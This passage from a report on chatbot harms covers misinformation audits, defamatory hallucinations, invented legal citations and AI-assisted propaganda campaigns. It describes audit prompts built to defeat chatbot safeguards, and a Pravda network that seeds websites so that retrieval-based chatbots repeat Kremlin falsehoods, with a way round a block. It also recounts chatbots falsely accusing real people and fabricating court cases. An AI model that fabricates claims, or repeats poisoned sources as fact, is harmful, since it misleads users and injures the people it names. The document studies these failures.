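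Hilton blamed the early training and the imitation of human answers for the habit of inventing, but thought that reinforcement learning could in theory correct it by rewarding honest uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right should give it only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

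With $c = 0$, as in most tests of language models, the model should always guess. With $c = 19$, it should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. But people have to work out which answers are right, and they are expensive and make mistakes, especially on difficult subjects. Hilton noted that even a perfectly calibrated model with a 95% threshold would still get up to one in twenty of its answers wrong.

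Both thought the problem could be reduced. Hilton expected that letting models look things up would help a lot. He also guessed, while calling it wild speculation, that about a hundred times as much human feedback would teach the models of the day to express their uncertainty well. Christiano expected progress on both faults. He thought that some kinds of false answer had not been a high enough priority for OpenAI to fix, but almost certainly would be once the product made significant money. This weakens the argument that criticism grows with routine use, because costly errors that annoy customers also give the company a reason to pay to fix them.

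Christiano thought people would probably use AI for hacking, perhaps even to create a self-replicating worm. He was unsure how the public would react, but expected people to call it misuse. Companies would then keep their models on their own servers, watch for abuse and stop the customers responsible, while the press blamed the hackers. If he was right, harm from malicious code could grow without much more criticism of chatbots.

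### Backlash or boredom?

In a May 2023 essay, the American evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the public was likely to turn against AI on moral grounds within 20 years. Researchers would leave a disreputable field, and investors and suppliers would stay away for fear of sharing the stigma. Strict laws would then be easier to pass. Miller thought he could already see the beginnings of this backlash on social media.

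Miller and the reconstructed argument both point to more criticism, but they differ on the cause. Miller thought a backlash would start from vivid, newsworthy events. He discussed unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence at length as triggers, and treated propaganda as a lesser one. So even if the backlash happened as he described, we would learn very little from it about the three harms considered here.

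*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum essay from spring 2023, made a milder forecast, also based on events. Its author expected more scares to shift public opinion, having seen the aggressive early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat cause a media furore and apparently change some sceptics' minds. However, the essay was about the danger of AI destroying humanity, and its evidence came from a handful of commentators. The author also worried that opinion might polarise as it had over climate change, where about half of the American public grew more sceptical while experts moved towards agreement. A polarised public could argue much more about AI without being more worried on average.

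The American economist Anthony Downs had described the opposite course half a century earlier. In the reconstructed argument, novelty protects a technology, because people are having too much fun to complain. For Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, novelty attracts alarm, and the alarm fades when people get used to the problem. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages:

1. A problem exists, and some experts worry about it, but the public has not noticed.
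2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident of a quick solution. (Simonpoli (2023) gives the murder of George Floyd as a modern example of such an event.)
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and would take away things that many of them enjoy.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and usually another issue is gaining attention by then.
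5. The problem returns to the background, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought that only some problems went through the cycle, usually those that hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and were no longer exciting. The harms from chatbots plausibly meet the first two conditions, since most users never suffer a serious injury from a false answer and many find the product useful. The third is less certain, because developers keep releasing models that can do new things, both helpful and harmful.

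Another reason to doubt that the model fits is that Downs was explaining changes in attention that were much faster than changes in the problem itself. He thought that conditions were usually worst before the public took an interest. With chatbots, the technology and the number of users were changing quickly at the same time as opinion. People may stay worried about a problem that keeps growing, when they would grow bored with a stable one. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints a long extract from Downs, observes that the economy, which affects most people directly, has held Americans' attention in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem.

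Downs also expected that the agencies and programmes a government creates during the alarm would usually survive it, and that the issue would keep more attention than it had before. Peters and Hogwood found some support for this. In five policy areas, including defence, welfare and transport, organisational activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. They measured changes to government bodies, which is only indirect evidence about the public. Still, if chatbots follow the same pattern, newspaper coverage could fall while regulation and lawsuits increase. Whether researchers find that criticism grew or faded will therefore depend on which of these they count.

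### What would count for or against each forecast

Alexander and Miller gave dates, and Alexander also gave numbers. For most of the other forecasts, the tests are inferred from the forecasters' arguments.

| Forecast | Who and when | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism grows as the novelty fades | Reconstruction; the nearest source is Axios, December 2022 | Complaints, lawsuits and public concern keep rising for years after launch | They level off or fall while use keeps growing |
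| Chatbots add little harm, because the information is easy to find | Christiano, December 2022 | Investigators find that offenders gained little beyond convenience | Serious attacks that the offenders could not have managed without a chatbot |
| False answers are harder to fix than compliance with harmful requests | Hilton, December 2022 | Refusals become reliable in practice while models still make things up | Invented answers become rare while refusals remain easy to get round |
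| People treat AI-assisted hacking as misuse | Christiano, December 2022 | Companies and governments respond mainly by monitoring and banning users | They respond mainly by treating the model as a defective product |
| Cheap text brings a flood of misinformation | Marcus, December 2022 | States and extremists publish AI-written falsehoods on a scale not seen before | Their output stays near earlier levels, or humans still write most of it |
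| More sophisticated attackers make better use of AI tools | Shykevich, in Silicon Republic, early 2023 | Threat reports describe capable groups using AI in real attacks | Use remains confined to novices and simple tools |
| Chatbots posing as friends remain rare | Alexander, early 2023 | In 2030, fewer than 10% of his readers report such a friend | 10% or more do |
| New scares shift public opinion | *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, spring 2023 | Concern rises after incidents and stays higher | Concern soon returns to its old level |
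| A moral backlash slows AI | Miller, May 2023 | By 2043, stigma drives away researchers, investors and suppliers | Talent and money keep coming despite public hostility |
| AI has at most modest effects on misinformation | Simon and colleagues, October 2023 | Supply rises, but people consume and believe about as much misinformation as before | Consumption or false belief rises because of AI-written content |
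| Public concern peaks and then fades, to a level above where it began | Downs, 1972, as a general model | Concern falls from a peak although the problem remains unsolved | Concern keeps rising, or falls only because the problem has shrunk |

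## How often do chatbots state falsehoods now, and who has been harmed?

Checking Hilton's forecast that false answers would be hard to fix requires repeating a test over the years. In its 2023 tests, NewsGuard mostly told chatbots to write false articles, but in July 2024 it began a regular audit that also includes neutral questions. The widely reported claim that chatbot falsehoods doubled in a year comes from this audit.

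### How an audit works

An audit puts a fixed set of prompts to several chatbots and scores the answers. In each round of NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten false claims that are spreading online about politics, health, international affairs or companies. They put each claim to each chatbot in three ways:

- A neutral prompt asks about the claim without suggesting an answer.
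- A leading prompt assumes that the claim is true and asks for details.
- A malicious prompt tries to get the chatbot to write misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to defeat its protections.

Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts. An answer counts as a debunk if it refutes the claim, and as a non-response if the chatbot declines or says it doesn't know enough. An answer counts as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even with a note urging caution.

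*AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), which reports on the June 2025 round, gives an example from the war between Israel and Iran. People were sharing a flight-tracking screenshot as proof that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, and none of them had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data showed this, and six repeated the claim as fact. Britain's Telegraph and an Australian news site had also carried the story, so a chatbot that searched the web would have found respectable outlets supporting it.

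The false-claim rate is not the chance that a given chatbot answer is false, because every prompt concerns a falsehood in circulation and a third of the prompts are written as if by a propagandist. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the leading and malicious prompts by saying that real users also arrive with assumptions and agendas. Some certainly do, but that doesn't show that they make up two-thirds of users, which is the share of prompts that are leading or malicious.

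Ten claims is also a small number. With ten chatbots, each claim accounts for 30 of the 300 answers, so one hoax that every chatbot repeats as fact every time adds ten percentage points to the rate.

### Did falsehoods double?

In August 2025, the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated false claims in response to 35% of prompts, up from 18% a year earlier (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). Over the same period, the share of prompts they did not answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard linked the two changes, explaining that the chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining questions about the news, so they now answered from whatever they found online, including sites set up by propagandists.

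NewsGuard named the chatbots for the first time in this round, and The Decoder published most of the figures. Inflection's Pi repeated false claims 57% of the time, Perplexity 47%, ChatGPT and Meta AI 40%, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat 37%, Google's Gemini 17% and Anthropic's Claude 10%. The overall average of 35% implies that the other two, Grok and You.com's assistant, averaged about a third. Perplexity had debunked every claim in August 2024. Euronews (2025) noted that NewsGuard did not explain Perplexity's decline beyond pointing to users' complaints on Reddit. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that none of the ten companies answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

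These scores are based on 30 prompts per chatbot. Claude gave three false answers, Gemini five and Pi 17. The two-answer difference between Claude and Gemini is weak evidence for ranking them, but the gap between either of them and Pi is harder to attribute to chance.

The doubling is a correct description of the share of all prompts. It looks different as a share of the prompts that the chatbots actually answered. If $F$ is the false-claim rate and $N$ the non-response rate, the false share of answers is

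$$\frac{F}{1-N}.$$

NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor* for August 2024 recorded 18% false claims, 31% non-responses and 51% debunks, so about 26% of the answers given (18/69) contained false claims. In August 2025 the chatbots answered every prompt, and 35% of answers contained false claims, an increase of about a third. Debunks also increased, from 51% to 65% of all prompts. NewsGuard's "fail rate", which counts both false claims and non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release.

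So a person who asked one of these questions in 2025 was more likely than in 2024 to get a true answer, and also more likely to get a false one. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people did when a chatbot declined to answer. People who then found a reliable article were better off with the refusals, while those who gave up or believed the rumour anyway lost little when the refusals ended. The original comparison makes more sense for malicious prompts, because a chatbot that declines to write propaganda has done what its developers wanted, even though NewsGuard's fail rate counts this against it.

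The comparison also depends heavily on the month. The table shows the eight rounds from 2024 and 2025 for which NewsGuard published all three rates, including the first in July 2024, those in September, October and November 2024, and the one in July 2025. The last column applies the formula above.

| Round | False claims | Non-responses | Debunks | False share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
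| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The share of answers that were false has no obvious trend. It averaged 31% over the five rounds in 2024 and 29% over the three in 2025. If NewsGuard had started its anniversary comparison a month earlier, it would have found that the share had halved, from 42% to 21%. Non-responses clearly became rarer over the same period.

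The July 2025 round is awkward for NewsGuard's explanation too. Chatbots had almost stopped declining by then, but their false-claim rate was only 20%. The last five points of non-responses can explain at most five of the fifteen points by which false claims rose in August. NewsGuard itself put July's good result down to a quiet month with few breaking stories, and it blamed June's bad one on the war and other fast-moving events. The difficulty of the news probably accounts for much of the variation between rounds. (The June and July rounds in 2025 also covered 11 chatbots, and the August round ten.)

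NewsGuard later moved to quarterly rounds. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, on ten claims and announced a false-claim rate of "more than 28%", well inside the earlier range (NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026)). The announcement of the next round, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), lists the same 11 chatbots and another ten claims but gives no rate. Neither announcement gives figures for individual chatbots.

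### Why other tests disagree

The American broadcaster NPR, working with NewsGuard, got a more encouraging result in the summer of 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, they wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. They put the 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of a question asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

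NPR also put the questions to search engines, which makes the test unusually useful because someone who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably search the web. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and it counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if nothing in it challenged the falsehood. On this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links beneath them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the falsehood most of the time.

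The chatbots' lead is more impressive because the rule for search engines was lenient: a page with nine false links and one good one passed. But a reader can compare ten links, while a chatbot gives one answer, and a warning may come too late in it to help. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the false claim to a French magazine that had never reported it. Its answer did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

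Much of the difference between NPR's three-quarters and the 65% of August 2025 may come from the choice of chatbots. NPR left out Pi and Perplexity, which had done worst. Five of its six chatbots have published scores from August 2025, and those five averaged 71% debunks, even though that round included malicious prompts and NPR's test did not. The false stories NPR tested were also up to seven months old, so fact-checkers had often had time to publish corrections, while NewsGuard's regular audit tests claims in the month when they are spreading.

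Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, set a harder test. Over five months, its staff asked several models about claims they were investigating, before publishing their own fact checks. Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors in August, most of them about pictures and videos. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models mistook an AI-generated image of the Earth for a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission, and the Gemini models still did so after Full Fact published its correction. Grok also wrongly said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

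OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested models through the API and had included old ones. This is a fair criticism of how well the test represents the consumer apps, especially for Gemini 2.5, which made many of the errors, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made some too. The 39 errors are a count and cannot be compared with NPR's percentage. The two tests are compatible, because chatbots can be fairly good at rejecting written propaganda that someone has already debunked and poor at judging a new video. Full Fact's later benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fits this explanation. Full Fact asked models the same 22 written questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. On some of the more sensitive questions, no model repeated the core misinformation. Models more typically gave out-of-date figures or presented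 rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

The results for ordinary news questions vary just as widely. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC stories. The best system got 95.6% right. Accuracy was 16 or 17 points lower when questions needed written answers. On questions altered to include a false detail, such as who had said something, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time.

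This result probably differs from NPR's because the falsehoods in NPR's leading questions were public stories with published corrections, while the Stanford team invented its own. No fact check exists for an invented detail, so the chatbot has to detect without one that the question does not match the news story.

Other audits report higher rates because they count any error anywhere in an answer. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed over 3,000 answers for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union and found factual inaccuracies in 20% and a significant problem, most often with sourcing, in 45% (Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025)). The start-up Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections (Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026)). Forum AI graded the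 answers with its own AI model (The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026)), so any mistakes the model made affect that figure.

How often chatbots state falsehoods depends on what they are asked. The best systems are wrong about one time in twenty when asked a clear question about a well-reported story. Error rates of a quarter or a third are common for questions about days-old rumours or questions that already contain a mistake, and some systems do far worse.

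### Languages, and the quality of what chatbots find

Users of some languages get worse answers. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reported NewsGuard's audit in seven languages, with fail rates, including non-responses, of 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in both English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. Sadeghi and colleagues blamed the results in Russian and Chinese on state-controlled and low-quality sources. NPR cited a study in Nature in which models described China's government more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese.

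In the Stanford test, accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. The models read Hindi well, but their search tools often failed to find the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same broad topic. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Across all languages, over 70% of the errors came from finding nothing relevant or answering from the wrong source, and chatbots that found the right article almost always answered correctly.

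Propagandists could exploit this dependence on sources, and NewsGuard believes Russia already does. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. By NewsGuard's count, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread 207 false claims. The sites attract few human readers, and NewsGuard concluded that the network's purpose is to "infect" AI models. In August 2025, its analysts asked the ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, a story that came from the network. Six of them, including Claude, said he had. The Decoder reported that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK.

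The rival explanation, which Maxim Alyukov and colleagues argued for in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025, is that chatbots cite such sites mainly when no reliable source has covered the subject. In their small test, 5% of chatbot answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly when the question had few other sources. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, also found that chatbots are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NewsGuard attributes such differences in results to timing, because a test run weeks later can draw on reliable reports that have appeared since. In saying so, NewsGuard concedes much of the argument that chatbots rely on these sites when better ones are missing.

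Both explanations could be right, since one concerns the network's intentions and the other concerns why its articles get through. An operator who wants to influence chatbots would do best to write about obscure subjects, such as a remark by a Moldovan politician. NewsGuard's own figures give little support to the idea that volume alone is enough. When it devoted its May 2025 round to claims from the Pravda network, chatbots failed to counter them 24% of the time (NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025)), compared with 40% for the mixed claims of the following month. The story about the Chinese cargo plane fooled more than half of the chatbots, but it had help from established newspapers.

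The remedy depends on whether the main problem is deliberate feeding or gaps in accurate reporting. Companies can counter deliberate feeding by blocking the sites, although Copilot's switch to VK shows how a network can get round a block. Filling the gaps requires someone to publish accurate reports. Wack and other researchers found that fact checks may greatly improve models' answers once included in the training text.

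### False accusations

No case from the launch period involved a documented injury to an identifiable person, but chatbots soon produced false accusations against real people. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery. Hood had reported the bribery. He threatened to sue OpenAI but dropped the plan the next year.

Mark Walters, a radio host in the US state of Georgia, sued OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit, and it replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. The suit had nothing to do with him. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge reasoned that a reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors would not have taken the answer as fact, and that the journalist had not believed it. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI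 was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

In its ruling, the court gave weight to the warnings that had been OpenAI's main protection against invented facts at launch. That is reasonable when the reader is a sceptical journalist who checked the answer, but it would be harder to defend if the reader had believed the answer and acted on it.

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August without a court ruling and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The clearest claim of financial loss comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI search summary that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing the company, and it says customers cancelled contracts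 as a result.

European privacy law offers another route, because it requires companies to keep personal data accurate. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he was serving a sentence for murdering two of his sons, in an answer that correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, a newer version with web search no longer repeated the claim, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model.

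False accusations by chatbots are hard to count, because the person accused usually finds out only by asking about themselves or hearing about the answer from someone else. The small number of lawsuits reflects how hard they are to win more than how many false accusations there are. The claimant has to show that someone else read the falsehood, that the company was at fault and, usually, that the falsehood caused harm.

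### Invented cases in court

Courts have much better records of chatbot falsehoods in their own cases, because opposing lawyers and the judge can look up every case that a filing cites. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel of New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), in the American Bar Association's magazine, profiles Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a public database of later decisions about AI-invented material.

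It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026). The total had tripled in just over nine months, an average of about five new entries a day. A separate tracker of British cases, which includes suspected ones, reached 100 in October 2026, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

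Charlotin's database does not measure the harm exactly. It counts court decisions, so it leaves out fabrications that nobody caught and those that a judge handled without a written decision. It also includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total can grow because more people use chatbots, because judges and opponents have learned to check, or because contributors find older decisions.

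Use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of trainee lawyers in summer jobs said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined a sample of 114 cases and found that the lawyers caught overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. Large firms may use chatbots just as much but have more people to check the results.

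The harm here is more concrete than in most of the defamation cases. A litigant can lose an argument they might have won with a real precedent, a lawyer can be fined, and the other side has to pay someone to search for cases that don't exist. Judges complained to Bloomberg's reporters that the problem was distracting them from the merits of their cases.

Connecting a model to a library of real cases reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. Calculating a harm rate from the court decisions would require knowing how many filings are written with AI, which is difficult to establish. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes an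 attempt in four American states, where researchers used documented hallucination cases to calibrate software that detects AI-written filings. A filing that cites a fake case is easy to identify as a chatbot's work, but one with only real citations is much harder to tell from a human lawyer's.

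## Has chatbot-written propaganda changed what people believe?

Audits show what chatbots will write, but for propaganda to succeed, people have to see it, some of them have to believe it, and some of those have to act differently, for example by changing their vote. Researchers know a lot about the production of false text and something about how far it spreads. Most of the evidence about belief comes from experiments, and there is hardly any evidence about behaviour.

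### Why experts expected chatbots to help propagandists

The study by OpenAI researchers and others that The Star had reported on was *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, January 2023). The researchers drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience's opinions, but said the exact uses were unclear.

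Their argument about cost is simple. Suppose a propagandist pays writers $w$ an hour and each writes $L_h$ posts an hour, so that $n$ posts cost $nw/L_h$. With a language model, people only have to review drafts, at a rate of $L_r$ an hour. If a share $p$ of the drafts is usable and each costs $c$ to generate, then $n$ usable posts cost

$$\frac{n}{p}\left(\frac{w}{L_r} + c\right).$$

When $c$ is negligible, the model is cheaper than the writers if

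$$\frac{L_r}{L_h} > \frac{1}{p}.$$

For example, if one draft in five is usable, the model saves money as long as a person can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

The argument about scale was that a small group could pass for a crowd by using a model to word every post differently, since identical text often exposes fake accounts. The model could also argue with people one at a time.

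Goldstein and colleagues expected models to improve the quality of propaganda by helping propagandists who don't know their targets' language or culture. They also thought models would make long articles safer to produce. A website run by Russian military intelligence was exposed after its invented journalists began to plagiarise each other. Another Russian group then hired real freelancers who didn't know whom they were working for, but some of them investigated and found out. A model could make both the plagiarism and the freelancers unnecessary.

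In one field experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half of them written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators replied slightly less often to the GPT-3 emails on some topics, with no detectable difference on others. In another experiment, propaganda articles written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns.

The cost formula covers only the writing, so it is open to the same objection as Marcus's comparison with the Russian troll farms. Goldstein and colleagues knew this and listed four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience the text can influence. Chatbots soon gave nearly everyone the first two.

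### What operators have done with chatbots

The best field evidence on production comes from a single propaganda site, DC Weekly, which had ties to Russia and began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in September 2023. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025), writing in PNAS Nexus, found that the site then published more, and on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers rated the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. So AI increased the site's output without making it less convincing, much as the 2023 report had predicted. But the experiment didn't measure how many people came across the site by themselves or changed their minds because of it.

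Most other evidence comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have detected and usually stopped. OpenAI published its first on influence operations in May 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the Russian network Doppelganger and the Chinese network Spamouflage had used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages. Doppelganger also used them to translate articles, and Spamouflage used them to fix a website's code. Some of Spamouflage's posts received replies only from other fake accounts in the network.

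Later reports describe operations that still needed a lot of human work. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a Chinese operation against critics of the government. According to CyberScoop, the operation used hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts to post in bulk, forge documents and flood social media companies with bogus complaints about dissidents. OpenAI found only one ChatGPT account connected to the operation, which also used Chinese models.

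Some propagandists still copy text, a shortcut that models were supposed to make unnecessary. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write promotional posts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's own articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere online (Constantinescu, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, 2026). Copying takes even less effort than generating text, and an operator who only wants a website to look busy may not care about originality.

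A second Russian operation, which OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 and named "Dark Clark", went back to hiring people. It used an invented leader, Mia Clark, to run a supposed research platform in Latin America called the Social Research Center. The employees apparently believed the work was genuine, and they produced most of the centre's original material. OpenAI called it the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026)).

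The operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work. Their main use was writing reports to an unidentified superior, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* by the news site Bot Mutiny (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also created some propaganda with it, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. OpenAI said that this operation and an Iranian one exposed on the same day "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

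The Iranian operation is the better example of AI improving the quality of propaganda. Its operators worked mainly in Persian and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. They published under seven invented bylines. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, told NPR that the articles "looked and felt and read authentic to the point where" legitimate outlets published them (Ahmed, 2026, in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

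But the output was small. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published between July 2025 and October 2026, or about one per invented journalist per month. A few human freelancers could easily have written as many, so ChatGPT's main contribution was probably fluent English.

### Getting seen

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, to describe how far an operation has spread. An operation in Category 2 may be active on several platforms, but there is little sign that real people have picked up its content. The top categories are for operations that reach the mainstream and provoke a public reaction. The scale does not directly measure whether an operation changed what people believe.

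Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, wrote that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category 1 or 2. OpenAI put one operation on X at the low end of Category 2. The operation had an account called Focus Lens News with 17,000 followers, but OpenAI thought the account had probably been stolen and repurposed. OpenAI also found no evidence of meaningful breakout by the Chinese campaigns against American data centres described in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

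Another operation, "Stop News", had an AI newsreader on TikTok and YouTube. When OpenAI looked again in 2025, the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had received more than four reposts. Its 50 YouTube videos had been viewed about 255,000 times, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them. View counts can also include fake accounts and people who scrolled past without watching to the end.

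The two operations from October 2026 did better. OpenAI rated Dark Clark a 5, the highest rating it had given, and the Iranian articles a 4. During protests in Bolivia in May, the Russian group released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, the group spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians, and fact-checkers responded to a false video claiming that the government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

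In the Peruvian case, the operators claimed to have emailed schools, posing as Lima's education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles detest. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But operators who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI warned that the group also took credit for events it had nothing to do with.

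An official denial is evidence that a story reached enough people to worry someone in government. It is weaker evidence that many people believed the story, since officials may deny a rumour about the water supply before it has spread far, to prevent a harmful panic. Still, denials and fact checks are among the few changes in behaviour that these reports document, although they came from officials and journalists rather than the intended audience.

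The Iranian operation's articles reached further than its social media comments. The articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The comments, which ChatGPT wrote in batches in English and Persian, received few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI rated them only a 2. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, where those that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

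Even the articles may have had less influence than you would expect from a rating of 4. Johnson noted that they often attracted few comments or reactions. One of the outlets was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where users publish posts without staff review, so an article's appearance there doesn't show that it fooled an editor. An outlet's Facebook followers also don't necessarily see any given article.

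Chatbots help propagandists place articles in the news, though they aren't essential. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described the first Chinese group the company had seen place long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American news outlets. The group used ChatGPT to write them in Spanish, and some bylines named a Chinese company. The group's AI-written comments resembled Spamouflage's earlier attempts.

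These reports tend to support Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that attention is scarcer than text. However, OpenAI can describe only the operations it caught using its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that operators increasingly combine several companies' models. One likely Russian operation came back after a ban, and skilled operators may use open models that nobody monitors. OpenAI also rates the damage done with its own product, which is a reason for some caution about its low ratings. The two high ratings are more convincing, since the company gains less from publishing them.

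### Persuasion in experiments

Persuasive chatbots can change the opinions of people who talk to them or read what they write. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and the experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues.

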